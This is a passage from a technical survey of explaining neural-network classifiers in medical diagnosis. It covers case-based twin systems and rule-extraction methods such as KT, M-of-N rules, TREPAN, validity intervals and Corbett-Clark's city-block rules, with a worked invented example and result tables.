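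Cunningham and Nugent (2009) point out in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* that the nearest case is not always the best one to present. Their group had earlier suggested choosing a case between the new patient and the decision boundary. In the invented network, the new patient has findings A, B and C. A past patient who had the same three findings and the disease is a reasonable precedent. One who had the disease with only A and C is a stronger argument, because the new patient has all of that evidence and more. Lawyers call this an *a fortiori* argument. It works only if the extra finding counts towards the disease, and a doctor who sees the two records side by side can't always tell whether it does.

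### Is the retrieved case a reason?

A trained MLP classifies a new patient without looking up past ones, so its developers could delete every training record and the outputs would stay the same. All the training cases influenced the weights, but the most similar patient may have had hardly any effect on them. A retrieved case therefore illustrates the network's output but is not used to calculate it.

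Keane and Kenny distinguish between explaining how a system reached an answer and explaining why the answer is good, and past cases mainly do the latter. If a very similar patient turned out to have nerve root pain, that is evidence that the new patient has it too. But the evidence would be just as good if the network had reached its conclusion for a bad reason, so past cases are of limited help in finding the network's faults.

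Keane and Kenny call a network paired with a case-based explainer a "twin system". Both use the same data. The network makes the predictions, and the explainer retrieves cases using weights that describe what the network has learned. Keane and Kenny checked 1,102 search results and found 34 papers describing 21 different twin systems.

The network and the explainer can disagree. In *A Twin XCBR System Using Supportive and Contrastive Explanations*, Bayrak and Bach used an MLP to predict how much people would use a mobile app for managing low back pain. It was right in about 58 per cent of 69 test cases. The explainer searched for the most similar past user across all three usage levels, weighting the inputs by their SHAP values. In 48 of the 69 cases, that user belonged to the level the network had predicted, and the program labelled the retrieved case "supportive". It labelled the other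 21 "contrastive". Searching only the predicted level would have found a supportive case every time, but it would not have made the explanations more faithful.

Supportive cases can also make a network's mistakes look reasonable. In two experiments with 349 people, *Play MNIST For Me!* (2021) found that cases from a twin system led people to judge the network's wrong classifications as more correct.

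In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, Ford and Keane (2025) addressed this problem with a current twin system that classifies handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script that the participants did not know. The usual version displays the three most similar training images from the predicted class, so if the network mistakes an odd-looking 4 for a 5, users tend to see odd-looking 5s that resemble the 4. Ford and Keane's version displays typical members of the predicted class instead. It builds a prototype from the median value of each pixel across the class, then chooses the images closest to the prototype in the areas that matter most for the classification.

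The 98 participants saw 36 classifications, half of them wrong. Those who saw typical images judged 70 per cent of the classifications correctly and took about 13 seconds on each, while those who saw the most similar images judged 65 per cent correctly and took about 16 seconds. The group that saw typical images was also more sceptical of the network's mistakes, but overall trust in the system was about the same in both groups.

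Ford and Keane's formula ranks the training images only by how well each matches the prototype, without using the new image. Unless an earlier step narrows the choice, every digit that the network classifies as a 5 gets the same three examples. These examples show nothing about why the network classified a particular digit as a 5, so they aren't a faithful explanation, but they help people catch errors by making it easier to notice when the digit doesn't look like a 5.

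A past case can help explain a network's answer if the network used that case to calculate it. *Run Like a Neural Network, Explain Like k-Nearest Neighbor* (2025) describes a network that stores training cases and compares each new input with a sample of them. Each stored case has a learned range. Its activation is near 1 if the new input is well within that range and near 0 if the input is outside it. The network multiplies each activation by the case's learned weight, adds up the results for each class and chooses the class with the highest total. It presents the most active cases, the ones that contributed to the answer, as the explanation.

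The ranges could also be used to warn users that a case is novel, since an input far from every stored case activates almost none of the ranges. This would measure distance directly, whereas Vaughn's codes recorded only which side of each boundary a patient was on. But for images and text, the network compares features from another neural network, such as a ResNet, so a user can see which past cases counted towards the answer but not why the network treated them as similar.

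## Turning a trained network into if-then rules

A retrieved patient illustrates one decision but tells a doctor little about how the network would classify anyone else. Many researchers therefore tried to describe the whole network with if-then rules like MYCIN's, a task they called rule extraction. Most of their methods take one of two approaches.

Decompositional methods produce rules for when each hidden unit is active and rules for how the output depends on the hidden units, then substitute the first set into the second. The resulting rules lead from a patient's findings to a diagnosis without referring to the hidden units. Wermter and Sun (2000), in *Hybrid Neural Systems*, similarly describe rule extraction as finding the boundary each unit sets between possible inputs and rewriting it as an if-then-else rule. Alexander and Mozer, who extracted rules from sigmoid networks unit by unit,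 thought such rules could both explain a network and make it easier to transfer what it had learned.

Pedagogical methods treat the network as an oracle to which a program can submit any case. The program records the answers and learns rules from them, much as it could from a doctor's diagnoses. This avoids the need to interpret the hidden units, but it gives no information about them.

### Fu's search through the weights

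LiMin Fu's KT algorithm (short for "Knowledgetron") was an early decompositional method. Fu (1991), in *Rule Learning by Searching on Adapted Nets*, demonstrated it on the detection of wind shear with infrared sensors. Corbett-Clark describes how it works:

1. Treat each hidden unit as a switch, which is on (1) if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold and off (0) if not.
2. Find combinations of inputs that guarantee that the unit is on, and others that guarantee that it is off.
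3. Write each combination as a rule whose conclusion is a temporary symbol for the hidden unit.
4. Do the same for the output unit, with the temporary symbols as conditions.
5. Substitute the hidden units' rules into the output unit's rules, so that the temporary symbols drop out.
6. Remove conditions from the rules until accuracy on the training data changes significantly.

The search in step 2 resembles Gallant's test in MACIE. MACIE's units were switches, but a sigmoid unit can take any value between 0 and 1, so step 1 replaces the network with a different one. Fu tried to keep the difference small by making the input weights large before training, which pushes activations towards 0 or 1.

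In the invented network, each hidden unit has two weights of 2 and a threshold of 3. One finding is not enough to switch it on, but two are. The output unit also has a threshold of 3, and each hidden unit has a weight of 6, so either hidden unit is enough for "disease". Substitution gives two rules:

- If A and B, then disease.
- If C and D, then disease.

These rules, used earlier to illustrate fidelity, miss the four patients with exactly one finding from each pair. The errors come from step 1. For the patient with A and C, the two hidden units together add 3.23 to the output unit's total, just over the threshold, but KT rounds both activations down to 0, so the units add nothing.

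KT's rules for the opposite conclusion make the problem worse. The first hidden unit is off without B, and the second is off without D, so the program produces the rule "if not B and not D, then no disease". A doctor who looked up the patient with A and C would find that this rule clearly supports "no disease", which the network did not conclude. All four errors are in the same direction, so anyone who used the rules instead of the network would miss these patients.

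Making the sigmoids steeper does not solve this. Multiplying the hidden units' sums by five lowers the activation of a hidden unit with one finding from 0.269 to 0.007, and lowers the output for the patient with A and C from 0.557 to 0.051. KT's rules then match the network's conclusions for all 16 patients, but only because the steeper sigmoids changed those conclusions for four of them.

Corbett-Clark cites a proof that a sigmoid network can compute some yes/no functions that a network of switches with the same connections cannot. The invented network computes one such function. Its conclusion depends on whether the patient has zero, one or two findings from each pair, but a switch connected to one pair can only separate these three possibilities into two groups. No choice of weights or thresholds will therefore let the network of switches reproduce the invented network's conclusions in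 every case.

The search is also slow because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A later method by Krishnan, called COMBO, sorted the weights so that it could skip many combinations that could not yield a rule, but it still took exponential time in the worst case.

Corbett-Clark reports Fu's 1994 comparison of KT with C4.5, a standard program for learning decision trees from data. The two were equally accurate at predicting the outcome of hepatitis and at diagnosing an underactive thyroid. KT was more accurate only on a well-known data set about iris flowers, for which it needed five rules. Fu did not report how many rules it needed for the two medical problems. Without that number, it is hard to see what a doctor would gain from KT, since C4.5 was just as accurate on those problems without a network.

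### Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N rules

Searches like Fu's often return long lists of similar rules. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, give an example of four rules that each contain three of the same four conditions. A single rule, "if at least 3 of these 4 conditions hold", can replace all four. This is an M-of-N rule, which fires when at least M of its N conditions hold.

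Towell and Shavlik built their networks from rules that experts had already written, with a hidden unit for each intermediate concept, and then trained them on examples. The hidden units therefore had names, like the disease units in MACIE. This helps only if training leaves their meanings roughly intact, which Towell and Shavlik found was usually the case. Their procedure has six steps:

1. Group the connections into each unit that have similar weights. The program merges the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other.
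2. Replace every weight in a group with the group's average.
3. Drop groups that could never decide whether the unit is on, and groups that made no difference for any training example.
4. Freeze the remaining weights and retrain the thresholds, using steeper sigmoids, to repair the damage from the earlier steps.
5. Write a rule for each unit that compares a weighted count of its conditions with its threshold.
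6. Simplify this to M-of-N form, unless that would take more than five rules.

One of their examples is a unit with four weights of about 1.1 and three of about 6.1. Suppose its threshold is 11. All four weak inputs plus one strong input total only 10.5, while two strong inputs alone total 12.2. The weak inputs never affect the result, so the program drops them and writes "at least 2 of the 3 strong conditions".

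Simplification sometimes produces more than one rule. In another example, four conditions each have a weight of 5.1, three each have a weight of 3.5, and the threshold is 10. Three rules replace the arithmetic: the unit is on if two of the first group hold, if one of the first group and two of the second hold, or if all three of the second hold.

For the invented network, the first three steps change nothing, because the weights in each group are already equal and every input matters. If the thresholds also stay the same, the rules are "2 of A and B" for the first hidden unit, "2 of C and D" for the second, and "1 of the 2 hidden units" for the output. These are KT's rules in a different form, with the same four errors. Retraining the thresholds could raise the agreement to 14 patients at most. For example, it could produce the rule "(A or B) and (C or D)", which gives the right answer for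 the patient with A and C but the wrong answer for the patients with only A and B or only C and D.

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two DNA tasks. One was to recognise promoters, short sequences that start the expression of a gene, and the other was to find splice junctions, the boundaries of the sections that cells remove when making proteins. For promoters, the program reduced a network with 3,000 connections to nine rules, which Towell and Shavlik admit are "somewhat murky". Their own exhaustive search, similar to Fu's, produced an average of 322 rules on the same task. On new sequences, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the networks, while the rules from the exhaustive search were clearly less accurate.

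They also measured how often the rules gave the same answer as the network on the training examples, and separated the cases that the network got right from those it got wrong:

| Task | Method | All cases | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions | exhaustive search | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | M-of-N | 93% | 95% | 31% |
| Promoters | exhaustive search | 87% | 90% | 24% |
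| Promoters | M-of-N | 99% | 98% | 10% |

(The 99 per cent must be slightly too high, since it should lie between the two figures to its right.)

The last column matters most for finding out why a network made a mistake. When the network was wrong about a promoter, the M-of-N rules gave the network's wrong answer only one time in ten. Because the task has only two classes, they gave the correct answer the other nine times. These percentages are based on few errors, since a trained network makes few on its own training examples, but the pattern is the same in all four rows.

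Towell and Shavlik convincingly explain why extracted rules can be more accurate than the network on new cases. The network uses many weak connections to fit peculiarities of individual training examples, and extraction discards these connections. The rules were more accurate for splice junctions, although not by a statistically significant margin. Greater accuracy is a benefit for someone who wants a good classifier. But rules can only be more accurate than a network if they disagree with it, and the weak connections they leave out may cause the network's mistakes.

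### Setiono's clusters of activations

Rudy Setiono, at the National University of Singapore, developed a method that does not treat hidden units as switches. As Corbett-Clark describes it, the program first prunes every connection the network doesn't need. It then runs the training cases through the network, records each hidden unit's activations and groups them into a few typical values. One set of rules links combinations of these values to the output, and another links the inputs to each value. Merging the two sets removes the hidden units from the rules.

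This works for the invented network. Each hidden unit takes only three values, 0.047, 0.269 and 0.731, which we can call low, middle and high. The output exceeds 0.5 if either unit is high or if both are middle. A unit is high if both of its findings are present and middle if exactly one is. Merging these rules gives:

- If A and B, then disease.
- If C and D, then disease.
- If exactly one of A and B, and exactly one of C and D, then disease.

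The third rule covers the four patients whom KT missed, so the agreement is now 16 out of 16. But if the program puts 0.047 and 0.269 in one group and uses their average, the third rule disappears. Setiono's program checks accuracy on the training data as it runs, so it would detect the loss only if some of those four patients were in that data.

Pruning matters because a hidden unit with many inputs needs complicated rules. If a unit still has too many inputs after pruning, the program splits it. *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting* (Setiono, 1997) describes how the program trains a small extra network to reproduce the unit's typical values, with one output for each value, and extracts rules from that network in the same way. The program repeats this until every hidden unit has few enough inputs.

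Corbett-Clark reports that pruning reduced a network for splice junctions from 1,220 weights to 16, and one that distinguished sonar echoes of metal cylinders from those of rocks from 186 to 15. The program extracted 16 rules from the first and eight from the second, with roughly the same accuracy as the networks. These rules describe the pruned networks. Whether they also describe the original networks depends on how often pruning changed an answer, which cannot be determined from accuracy alone because two classifiers can make the same number of mistakes on different cases.

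Setiono and colleagues wanted to show that networks could compete with decision trees as a source of readable rules. In *NeuroRule*, first published in 1995, Lu, Setiono and Liu (2017) addressed the objection that networks were unsuitable for mining large databases because people could not verify or interpret what the networks had learned. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, Setiono and Liu found that rules from networks were comparable with those from decision trees in accuracy, number and average length.

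Setiono (2000) applied the approach to medicine in *Generating concise and accurate classification rules for breast cancer diagnosis*. Selecting the relevant inputs and removing records with missing values produced shorter and more accurate rules than earlier ones for the disease. Some of the improvement may not carry over to a clinic, where doctors cannot leave out patients whose test results are incomplete.

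For heart disease, Setiono and Liu used NeuroLinear, a program that produces rules whose conditions can combine several measurements in a weighted sum. An invented example is "age plus half the blood pressure is above 130". A network's boundaries usually depend on several measurements at once, so describing them takes far fewer rules with such conditions than with conditions on single measurements. But a doctor who knows what high blood pressure means would still have to work out what a high value of this sum means.

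### Taha and Ghosh on breast cancer

Ismail Taha and Joydeep Ghosh tried both routes on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which contain measurements of cells from breast lumps. Corbett-Clark describes three methods they used, including a pedagogical one that runs the network on every possible combination of inputs and turns the outputs into rules. This would take 16 runs and give a perfect result for the invented network, but it would take 281 trillion runs for Vaughn's back-pain network, which has 48 inputs.

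This method also requires yes/no inputs, so Taha and Ghosh had to split every cell measurement at a threshold, which worsened its results. Their two decompositional methods did better. One sorts each hidden unit's weights by size to find strong combinations, and attaches a certainty factor to each rule, as MYCIN did, to indicate how strongly the unit responds. The other divides each measurement into intervals and uses linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, to find combinations that push a hidden unit above a threshold. Both produced small, accurate rule sets that compared well with those from KT, C4.5 and Setiono and Liu's program.

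Taha and Ghosh then ordered the rules to get the best performance on the training data. This is sensible for diagnosis, but it fits the rules to the true diagnoses rather than to the network's answers, and the two may differ.

### TREPAN: a decision tree learned from the network

Craven and Shavlik developed the best-known pedagogical method, TREPAN. It builds a decision tree, and each path through the tree amounts to an if-then rule. The procedure is as follows:

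1. Replace the diagnosis of every training patient with the network's answer, so that the tree learns to imitate the network.
2. Choose which part of the tree to extend. The program multiplies the share of cases that reach each endpoint by the share of those that the tree gets wrong, and extends the endpoint with the highest result.
3. Invent more patients who would reach this endpoint, until there are at least 1,000 cases in total, and record the network's answers for them.
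4. Find the single yes/no test that best separates the classes, then try to improve it by turning it into an M-of-N test.
5. Stop extending a branch when nearly all its cases belong to one class, and stop altogether when the tree contains 15 tests.

Step 3 is TREPAN's main advantage. An ordinary tree program divides its training patients at every test, so it has only a handful of cases on which to base the later tests. TREPAN can always query the network for more answers.

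For the invented network, suppose all 16 combinations are equally common. The program begins with a test of one finding, say A. It then adds findings one at a time, and each time it either keeps the number required or raises it by one, whichever separates the classes better. The test becomes "at least 1 of A and B", then "at least 1 of A, B and C", and finally "at least 2 of A, B, C and D", which separates the classes perfectly. The finished tree has one test, while an ordinary tree would need nine because it can test only one finding at a time.

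Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on records of 303 patients from Cleveland, each with 13 facts related to heart disease. They compared it with C4.5 and with ID2-of-3, a program that also uses M-of-N tests but learns directly from the patients' diagnoses:

| | Network | C4.5 | ID2-of-3 | TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new patients | 84.5% | 71.0% | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Tests in the tree | | 17.5 | 15.7 | 11.8 |
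| Conditions in those tests | | 17.5 | 48.8 | 20.8 |

TREPAN's fidelity was 94.1 per cent, so its trees disagreed with the networks on roughly 18 of the 303 patients. Its trees were about 11 percentage points more accurate than C4.5's and not much longer. This is the strongest medical result for rule extraction in the 1990s, because the network outperformed the readable alternatives here and the tree kept most of that advantage. Results on three other problems were similar, with fidelities from 85.7 to 95.9 per cent.

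The program invents patients by drawing each value separately, according to how common it is in the training data, so it can create impossible records, just as changing one input at a time can. Some of the tree's tests may then reflect how the network handles these records. Craven and Shavlik measured fidelity on real patients, so the impossible records do not inflate their figures. But the tree is limited to 15 tests, and any used to separate impossible records leave fewer for real patients.

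TREPAN uses only a classifier's outputs, so it works with any classifier, however it was trained. Craven and Shavlik mention that it could also be applied to nearest-neighbour methods. Because TREPAN relies only on outputs, its trees don't show how the classifier produces them.

### Networks designed to be readable

Another option is to restrict the network before training so that rules can be read from it afterwards. Guido Bologna's Interpretable Multi-Layer Perceptron, which Corbett-Clark describes, connects each hidden unit to only one input and makes the unit either on or off. A hidden unit then stands for something like "temperature above 38 °C", which a doctor can understand directly. One input can have several hidden units with different thresholds.

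Rules from this network involve no rounding because it has no intermediate activations. But the network can't be trained by backpropagation, which relies on how the penalty changes with each small change in a weight. A switch provides no such information, so Bologna used simulated annealing, a form of random search that gradually becomes less random.

There could also be a very large number of exact rules. To reduce it, Bologna trained C4.5 on the outputs of the hidden units, but the resulting rules no longer matched the network in every case. On breast cancer diagnosis, Australian credit-card applications and image segmentation, five to 30 rules were enough to achieve accuracy comparable to a standard MLP's. C4.5 alone was comparably accurate, so it is doubtful that these problems needed a network.

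Goodman and colleagues restricted their network in another way, by making each hidden unit a combination of input values joined by "and". The network was therefore a list of weighted rules from the start. It was about as accurate as a standard MLP. It needed 11 rules to diagnose breast cancer, but 194 to predict protein structure.

In *Learning M-of-N Concepts for Medical Diagnosis Using Neural Networks*, Hayashi, Setiono and Yoshida (2000) used a squashing function to keep each weight close to 1 or −1. Their inputs are 1 for a finding that is present and −1 for one that is absent. They argued that M-of-N rules may suit medical records best, and gave the example of a patient who probably has an illness because at least two of four symptoms are present, which is the same condition the invented network detects.

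When every weight is 1, a hidden unit counts the findings that are present. If k of N findings are present, the sum is k − (N − k), or 2k − N. With four findings, the sum is −2 when one is present and 0 when two are, so a unit with a bias of 1 has a positive total exactly when at least two are present. With a weight of −1, the unit counts the absence of that finding instead. Hayashi and colleagues call extracting rules from such a network trivial, and report concise and accurate rules for liver and bile duct disorders.

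Hayashi's 1990 rules for liver disease distinguished several grades of abnormality for each test. A network with two-valued inputs needs a separate input for each grade to do the same, and an M-of-N rule gives every condition the same importance. These restrictions make the rules easy to read but limit what the network can learn.

### The same answers for different reasons

Three of these methods give three descriptions of the invented network:

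| Rules for "disease" | How they arise | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| A and B, or C and D | hidden units as switches | 12 of 16 |
| A and B, or C and D, or one from each pair | hidden units with three levels | 16 of 16 |
| At least 2 of A, B, C and D | a tree learned from the network's answers | 16 of 16 |

The last description is the shortest and has perfect fidelity. But it does not show that the network has two hidden units or that it treats A and B as a pair. A doctor who reads it will assume that any two findings are equally good evidence, although the output is 0.842 for A and B and only 0.557 for A and C.

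This difference can matter in practice. Suppose a hospital wants fewer false alarms and raises the cut-off for "disease" from 0.5 to 0.6. Nobody could tell from the rule "at least 2 of 4" which patients this would affect. The diagnosis changes only for the four patients with one finding from each pair, so the remaining diagnoses of disease exactly match the rule "A and B, or C and D". The rules that had the lowest fidelity are the only ones that describe the network correctly at the new cut-off, because the pairs they contain come from its hidden units.

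Rounding can still cause errors. At the cut-off the hospital originally used, KT's rules gave the wrong answer for a quarter of the possible patients. High-fidelity rules are the better choice for a developer who wants to know what the network will conclude. Predicting how the network will behave after a change requires rules that also follow its calculation. Setiono's three levels meet both needs here only because each hidden unit takes just three values.

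### Rule extraction in 2026

Researchers still extract rules from small medical networks. In *From MLPs to Logic* (2026), Alsowail, Ho and Mackie combined the pedagogical approach with a network designed to be readable. They trained an MLP, fitted a decision tree to its outputs and turned each path through the tree into a rule. They then removed rules that contributed little and built the rest into a new network whose units are the rules.

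They used two data sets, one with 30 measurements for each of 569 breast cancer cases and the other with general health indicators for diabetes. They tried several ways of choosing which rules to keep:

| Classifier | Breast cancer: rules | Breast cancer: accuracy | Diabetes: rules | Diabetes: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original MLP | | 0.94 | | 0.77 |
| All extracted rules | 14 | 0.89 | 31 | 0.72 |
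| Rules left after removing a harmful group | 11 | 0.92 | 28 | 0.73 |
| Rules with the most important inputs | 5 | 0.90 | 11 | 0.66 |
| Rules with the highest Shapley values | 4 | 0.92 | 8 | 0.73 |

The Shapley values here divide the credit among rules instead of inputs. One rule for benign lumps dominated the breast cancer results, and removing it reduced the accuracy of the full rule set from 0.89 to 0.36.

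Four rules with an accuracy of 0.92 are far easier to check than an MLP with an accuracy of 0.94, but the 0.92 could be slightly too high. Alsowail and colleagues tested 469 smaller versions of the breast cancer rules to find the harmful group, and they describe only a training set and a test set. If they used the test patients to choose among these versions, the best version's score is partly due to luck.

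In both data sets, some smaller sets of rules were more accurate than the full set. Towell and Shavlik's explanation would predict this if the discarded rules fitted peculiarities of the training data. But the smaller sets did not necessarily match the MLP more closely. Alsowail and colleagues judged the removals by the patients' true diagnoses, so a rule that reproduced one of the MLP's mistakes would have looked harmful.

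The paper's introduction describes an exact translation of the MLP into logic, but the paper later explains that the tree only approximates the MLP and that only the step from tree to rules is exact. It defines fidelity for that approximation but reports accuracy instead. The new network can only reach conclusions that its rules allow, so the rules explain it faithfully. If a clinic kept the original MLP for its extra four points of accuracy on diabetes, the eight rules would explain a different classifier from the one its doctors were using.

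## Why faithful, complete and short rule sets conflict

Towell and Shavlik's nine rules for promoters and TREPAN's small trees for heart disease were short enough to read, but they sometimes contradicted the networks they were extracted from. Corbett-Clark argued in 1998 that no extraction program could generally avoid such contradictions without making the rule list much longer or leaving some patients without a rule.

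A network divides the space of possible patients into one region for each class, and the boundaries between regions usually slope or curve. An ordinary if-then rule, such as "if age is 40 to 60 and blood pressure is 120 to 150", describes a box with sides parallel to the axes. If the rule is never to contradict the network, the whole box must lie inside one region. A finite number of boxes cannot completely fill a region with a sloping or curved boundary, so the rules leave some possible patients uncovered.

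The same conflict appears with yes/no findings, which have no slopes. In the invented network, the rules "A and B" and "C and D" gave four wrong answers as a complete description of the disease. If the program gives no answer when neither rule applies, the two rules never contradict the network, but they cover only 7 of the 16 combinations. Covering all 16 takes ten such rules, six that conclude "disease" from a pair of findings and four that conclude "no disease" from three absent findings.

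### How much one box can cover

Suppose a network takes d non-negative measurements as input and outputs "no disease" whenever they add up to 1 or less. The inputs that produce this output fill a corner of the input space with a sloping boundary. With two measurements, this region is a triangle with an area of 1/2. With three, it is a pyramid with a volume of 1/6. In general, its volume is 1/d!, where d! is 1 × 2 × … × d.

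The largest box inside the region starts at the corner. Its far corner must also lie in the region, so the lengths of its sides can add up to 1 at most. For a fixed total, the product of the sides is greatest when they are all equal, so each side is 1/d and the volume is 1/dᵈ. The share of the region that the box covers is therefore

(1/dᵈ) / (1/d!) = d!/dᵈ

The share is 0.5 for two measurements, 0.094 for four, 0.00036 for ten and about 0.00000002 for twenty. Once there are several measurements, each additional one divides the share by about 2.7.

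Adding boxes covers more of the triangle, but the gains shrink. The first box leaves two smaller triangles of the same shape, and a box in each covers half of what is left. Three boxes cover 75 per cent of the triangle, seven cover 88 per cent and 15 cover 94 per cent, but no finite number covers all of it.

These figures measure volume, but real patients are not spread evenly. If most patients are far from the boundary, a few boxes may cover many of them, and those left without a rule will mostly be borderline cases.

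### Rules that provably agree with the network

Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* described a way to prove that a rule never contradicts a network. The program gives each unit a range of possible values, called a validity interval. It sets the input ranges to match the rule's conditions and assumes that the output is on the wrong side of the threshold. It then narrows the ranges by working forwards and backwards through the network. If a range becomes empty, the assumption was impossible, so the rule is correct.

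In the invented network, the rule "if A and C, then disease" can be proved by showing that an output of 0.5 or less is impossible when A and C are present. For such an output, 6·H1 + 6·H2 − 3 could not be positive, so H1 and H2 would add up to at most 0.5. Because A is present, H1 is at least 0.269, which would leave at most 0.231 for H2. But C is also present, so H2 is at least 0.269, and no value of H2 satisfies both limits.

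The program never accepts a false rule, but it may reject a true one because it analyses each layer of weights separately. It can find rules by starting from a single case and widening the range of values allowed for each input until it can no longer prove the rule.

Thrun tested this on a network that had learned how the position of a robot arm depends on the angles of its five joints. The rules had to distinguish safe positions from those in which the arm would hit the table.

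| Rules | Share of possible joint positions covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30.2% |
| 100 | 47.8% |
| 1,000 | 61.6% |
| 10,000 | 84.4% |

(Thrun's text also states that 11 rules cover more than half the space on average, which does not match these figures.)

Some rules were very general, and one covered 17.1 per cent of the space with an upper limit on just two joints. Closer to the table, the rules became much narrower. Thrun wrote that "neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that any technique could turn arbitrary networks into compact and accurate rules.

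Corbett-Clark reports similar results from Filer and Austin, who also used ranges to check that each box lay within one class. On a data set with only two measurements and 49 examples, they needed 947 rules to reach 88 per cent accuracy, against 96 per cent for the network. On another with four measurements, about 2,000 rules came close to the network's accuracy, and cutting them to about 60 lowered accuracy by roughly 20 per cent.

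The number of measurements cannot be the only reason for the 947 rules, since 15 well-chosen boxes cover 94 per cent of a triangle. The boundary may have been very irregular, or the program may have divided the space inefficiently.

### Straight segments and diamond-shaped rules

Corbett-Clark's own method tackled the poor fit between boxes and boundaries. First, the program finds out where the network's boundary is. It replaces each hidden unit's sigmoid with a series of straight segments and records the largest error on each segment. As long as every hidden unit stays on one segment, the total that reaches the output unit is an ordinary weighted sum of the inputs, with an error of at most

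h = Σⱼ |vⱼ| · hⱼ

where hⱼ is the largest error for hidden unit j and vⱼ is that unit's weight in the output. In the invented network, if each segment is accurate to within 0.005, the total is accurate to within 6 × 0.005 + 6 × 0.005 = 0.06. The patient with A and C has a total of 0.23, so the conclusion is still certain. Fu's on/off approximation, by contrast, changed this patient's total by 3.23 and reversed the conclusion.

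Second, the program uses rules with sloping sides. Each rule has a prototype, which is a reference patient, and adds up a new patient's differences from it:

Σᵢ |xᵢ − pᵢ| / uᵢ ≤ 1

Here xᵢ is the patient's value for measurement i, pᵢ is the prototype's value, and uᵢ is a scale that determines how much a difference counts. The rule applies if the total is 1 or less. The scale can differ for values above and below the prototype, and a difference in one direction may not count at all. For a category such as sex, the rule lists a contribution for each possible value.

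Corbett-Clark calls these city-block rules, because they measure distance like a journey along a grid of streets. With two measurements, the rule covers a diamond, and one side of the diamond can lie flat against a sloping boundary. The table gives the largest share of a region that a single rule can cover when the boundary is flat or part of a sphere:

| Measurements | Box, flat | Diamond, flat | Box, spherical | Diamond, spherical |
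|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.094 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.00036 | 1 | 0.004 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.00000002 | 1 | 0.000004 | 0.0025 |

Diamonds solve the problem for flat boundaries but only postpone it for curved ones.

Two city-block rules correctly cover all 16 combinations of findings in the invented network. The "disease" rule's prototype has all four findings, and each missing finding adds 0.4 to the distance, so the rule applies if no more than two are missing. This is equivalent to "at least 2 of A, B, C and D". The "no disease" rule's prototype has no findings, and each finding present adds 0.6, so the rule applies if at most one is present.

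### A 70-year-old patient

Corbett-Clark tried the method on 270 patients from the Cleveland heart-disease data, using 13 facts about each. The program produced one rule for heart disease and one for its absence. This is how they apply to a 70-year-old man:

| Fact | Patient | Contribution to "heart disease" | Contribution to "no heart disease" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | male | 0 | 0.141 |
| Chest pain | none | 0 | 0.213 |
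| Fasting blood sugar | low | 0 | 0 |
| Resting electrocardiogram | enlarged heart muscle | 0 | 0.050 |
| Angina during exercise | no | 0.051 | 0 |
| Thallium heart scan | normal | 0.183 | 0 |
| Age | 70 | 0.165 | 0.062 |
| Resting blood pressure | 130 | 0.103 | 0.094 |
| Cholesterol | 322 | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| Maximum heart rate | 109 | 0 | 0.260 |
| ST depression (an electrocardiogram change in exercise) | 2.4 | 0 | 0.142 |
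| Slope of the ST segment | flat | 0.076 | 0.081 |
| Major vessels visible in an X-ray test | 3 | 0 | 0.620 |
| **Total** | | **0.625** | **1.67** |

A contribution measures how far the patient is from the prototype, so it counts against the rule. For blood pressure, the patient's value is 130, the heart disease prototype's is 167 and the scale is 360.6, so the contribution is (167 − 130)/360.6 = 0.103. The first total is below 1, so the "heart disease" rule applies. The second total is above 1, mainly because of the three visible vessels, so the other rule does not apply.

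The first total is 0.375 below the limit of 1, so a doctor can work out which changes would certainly not alter the diagnosis. If the man's maximum heart rate were 180 and his blood pressure 80, for example, the total would be 0.93 and the rule would still apply. If the total rose above 1, this rule would no longer explain the network's conclusion, but the conclusion might still be the same.

There are only two rules, but each has 13 lines and a sum to work out. The method has moved some of the complexity from the number of rules into the rules themselves. We cannot tell from the geometry whether doctors would find these two rules easier than ten or twenty ordinary ones.

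### How many patients the rules covered

The two rules covered 245 of the 270 patients (91 per cent) and agreed with the network on every one. For the other 25, the program would give the network's conclusion without an explanation. These figures are for training data, since Corbett-Clark trained the network on all 270 patients. On 10,000 artificial patients, generated from a statistical model of the data, the two rules covered only 75 per cent. Corbett-Clark suspected that the statistical model spread these patients too widely, so coverage of real new patients could be higher.

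Two other problems gave similar results. One was diabetes in women of Pima descent living near Phoenix, Arizona, and the other was the Wisconsin breast cancer data. Because the rules always agreed with the networks, the counts also show how often each network was right about the patients whom no rule covered:

| Problem | Covered by two rules | Network correct where a rule applied | Network correct elsewhere |
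|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease (training data) | 245 of 270 (91%) | 222 of 245 (91%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Diabetes (test data) | 287 of 332 (86%) | 240 of 287 (84%) | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| Breast cancer (training data) | 556 of 699 (80%) | 554 of 556 (99.6%) | 130 of 143 (91%) |

(Some of the percentages in the thesis are wrong. It gives the heart network's accuracy as 70 per cent for patients without the disease and 95 per cent for those with it, but the counts, 139 of 150 and 102 of 120, come to 93 and 85 per cent.)

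In all three problems, the network was less accurate where no rule applied, so the message "no rule covers this patient" would have been a useful warning. For diabetes, the network was wrong for 40 per cent of patients without a rule and 16 per cent of the rest. This difference was much clearer than the one Vaughn's knowledge bounds produced for back pain. But a network output close to 0.5 might have given much the same warning without any rules.

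A rule could match the network's output and still be wrong about the patient. Of the 109 women in the test data who had diabetes, 36 met the conditions of the "no diabetes" rule. The network had also classified these 36 women as not having diabetes, and the rule correctly explained why.

Coverage could also be uneven. The breast cancer rules covered 94 per cent of the benign samples but only 126 of the 241 cancers (52 per cent). Using five rules instead of two raised the number of cancers covered to 165 (68 per cent).

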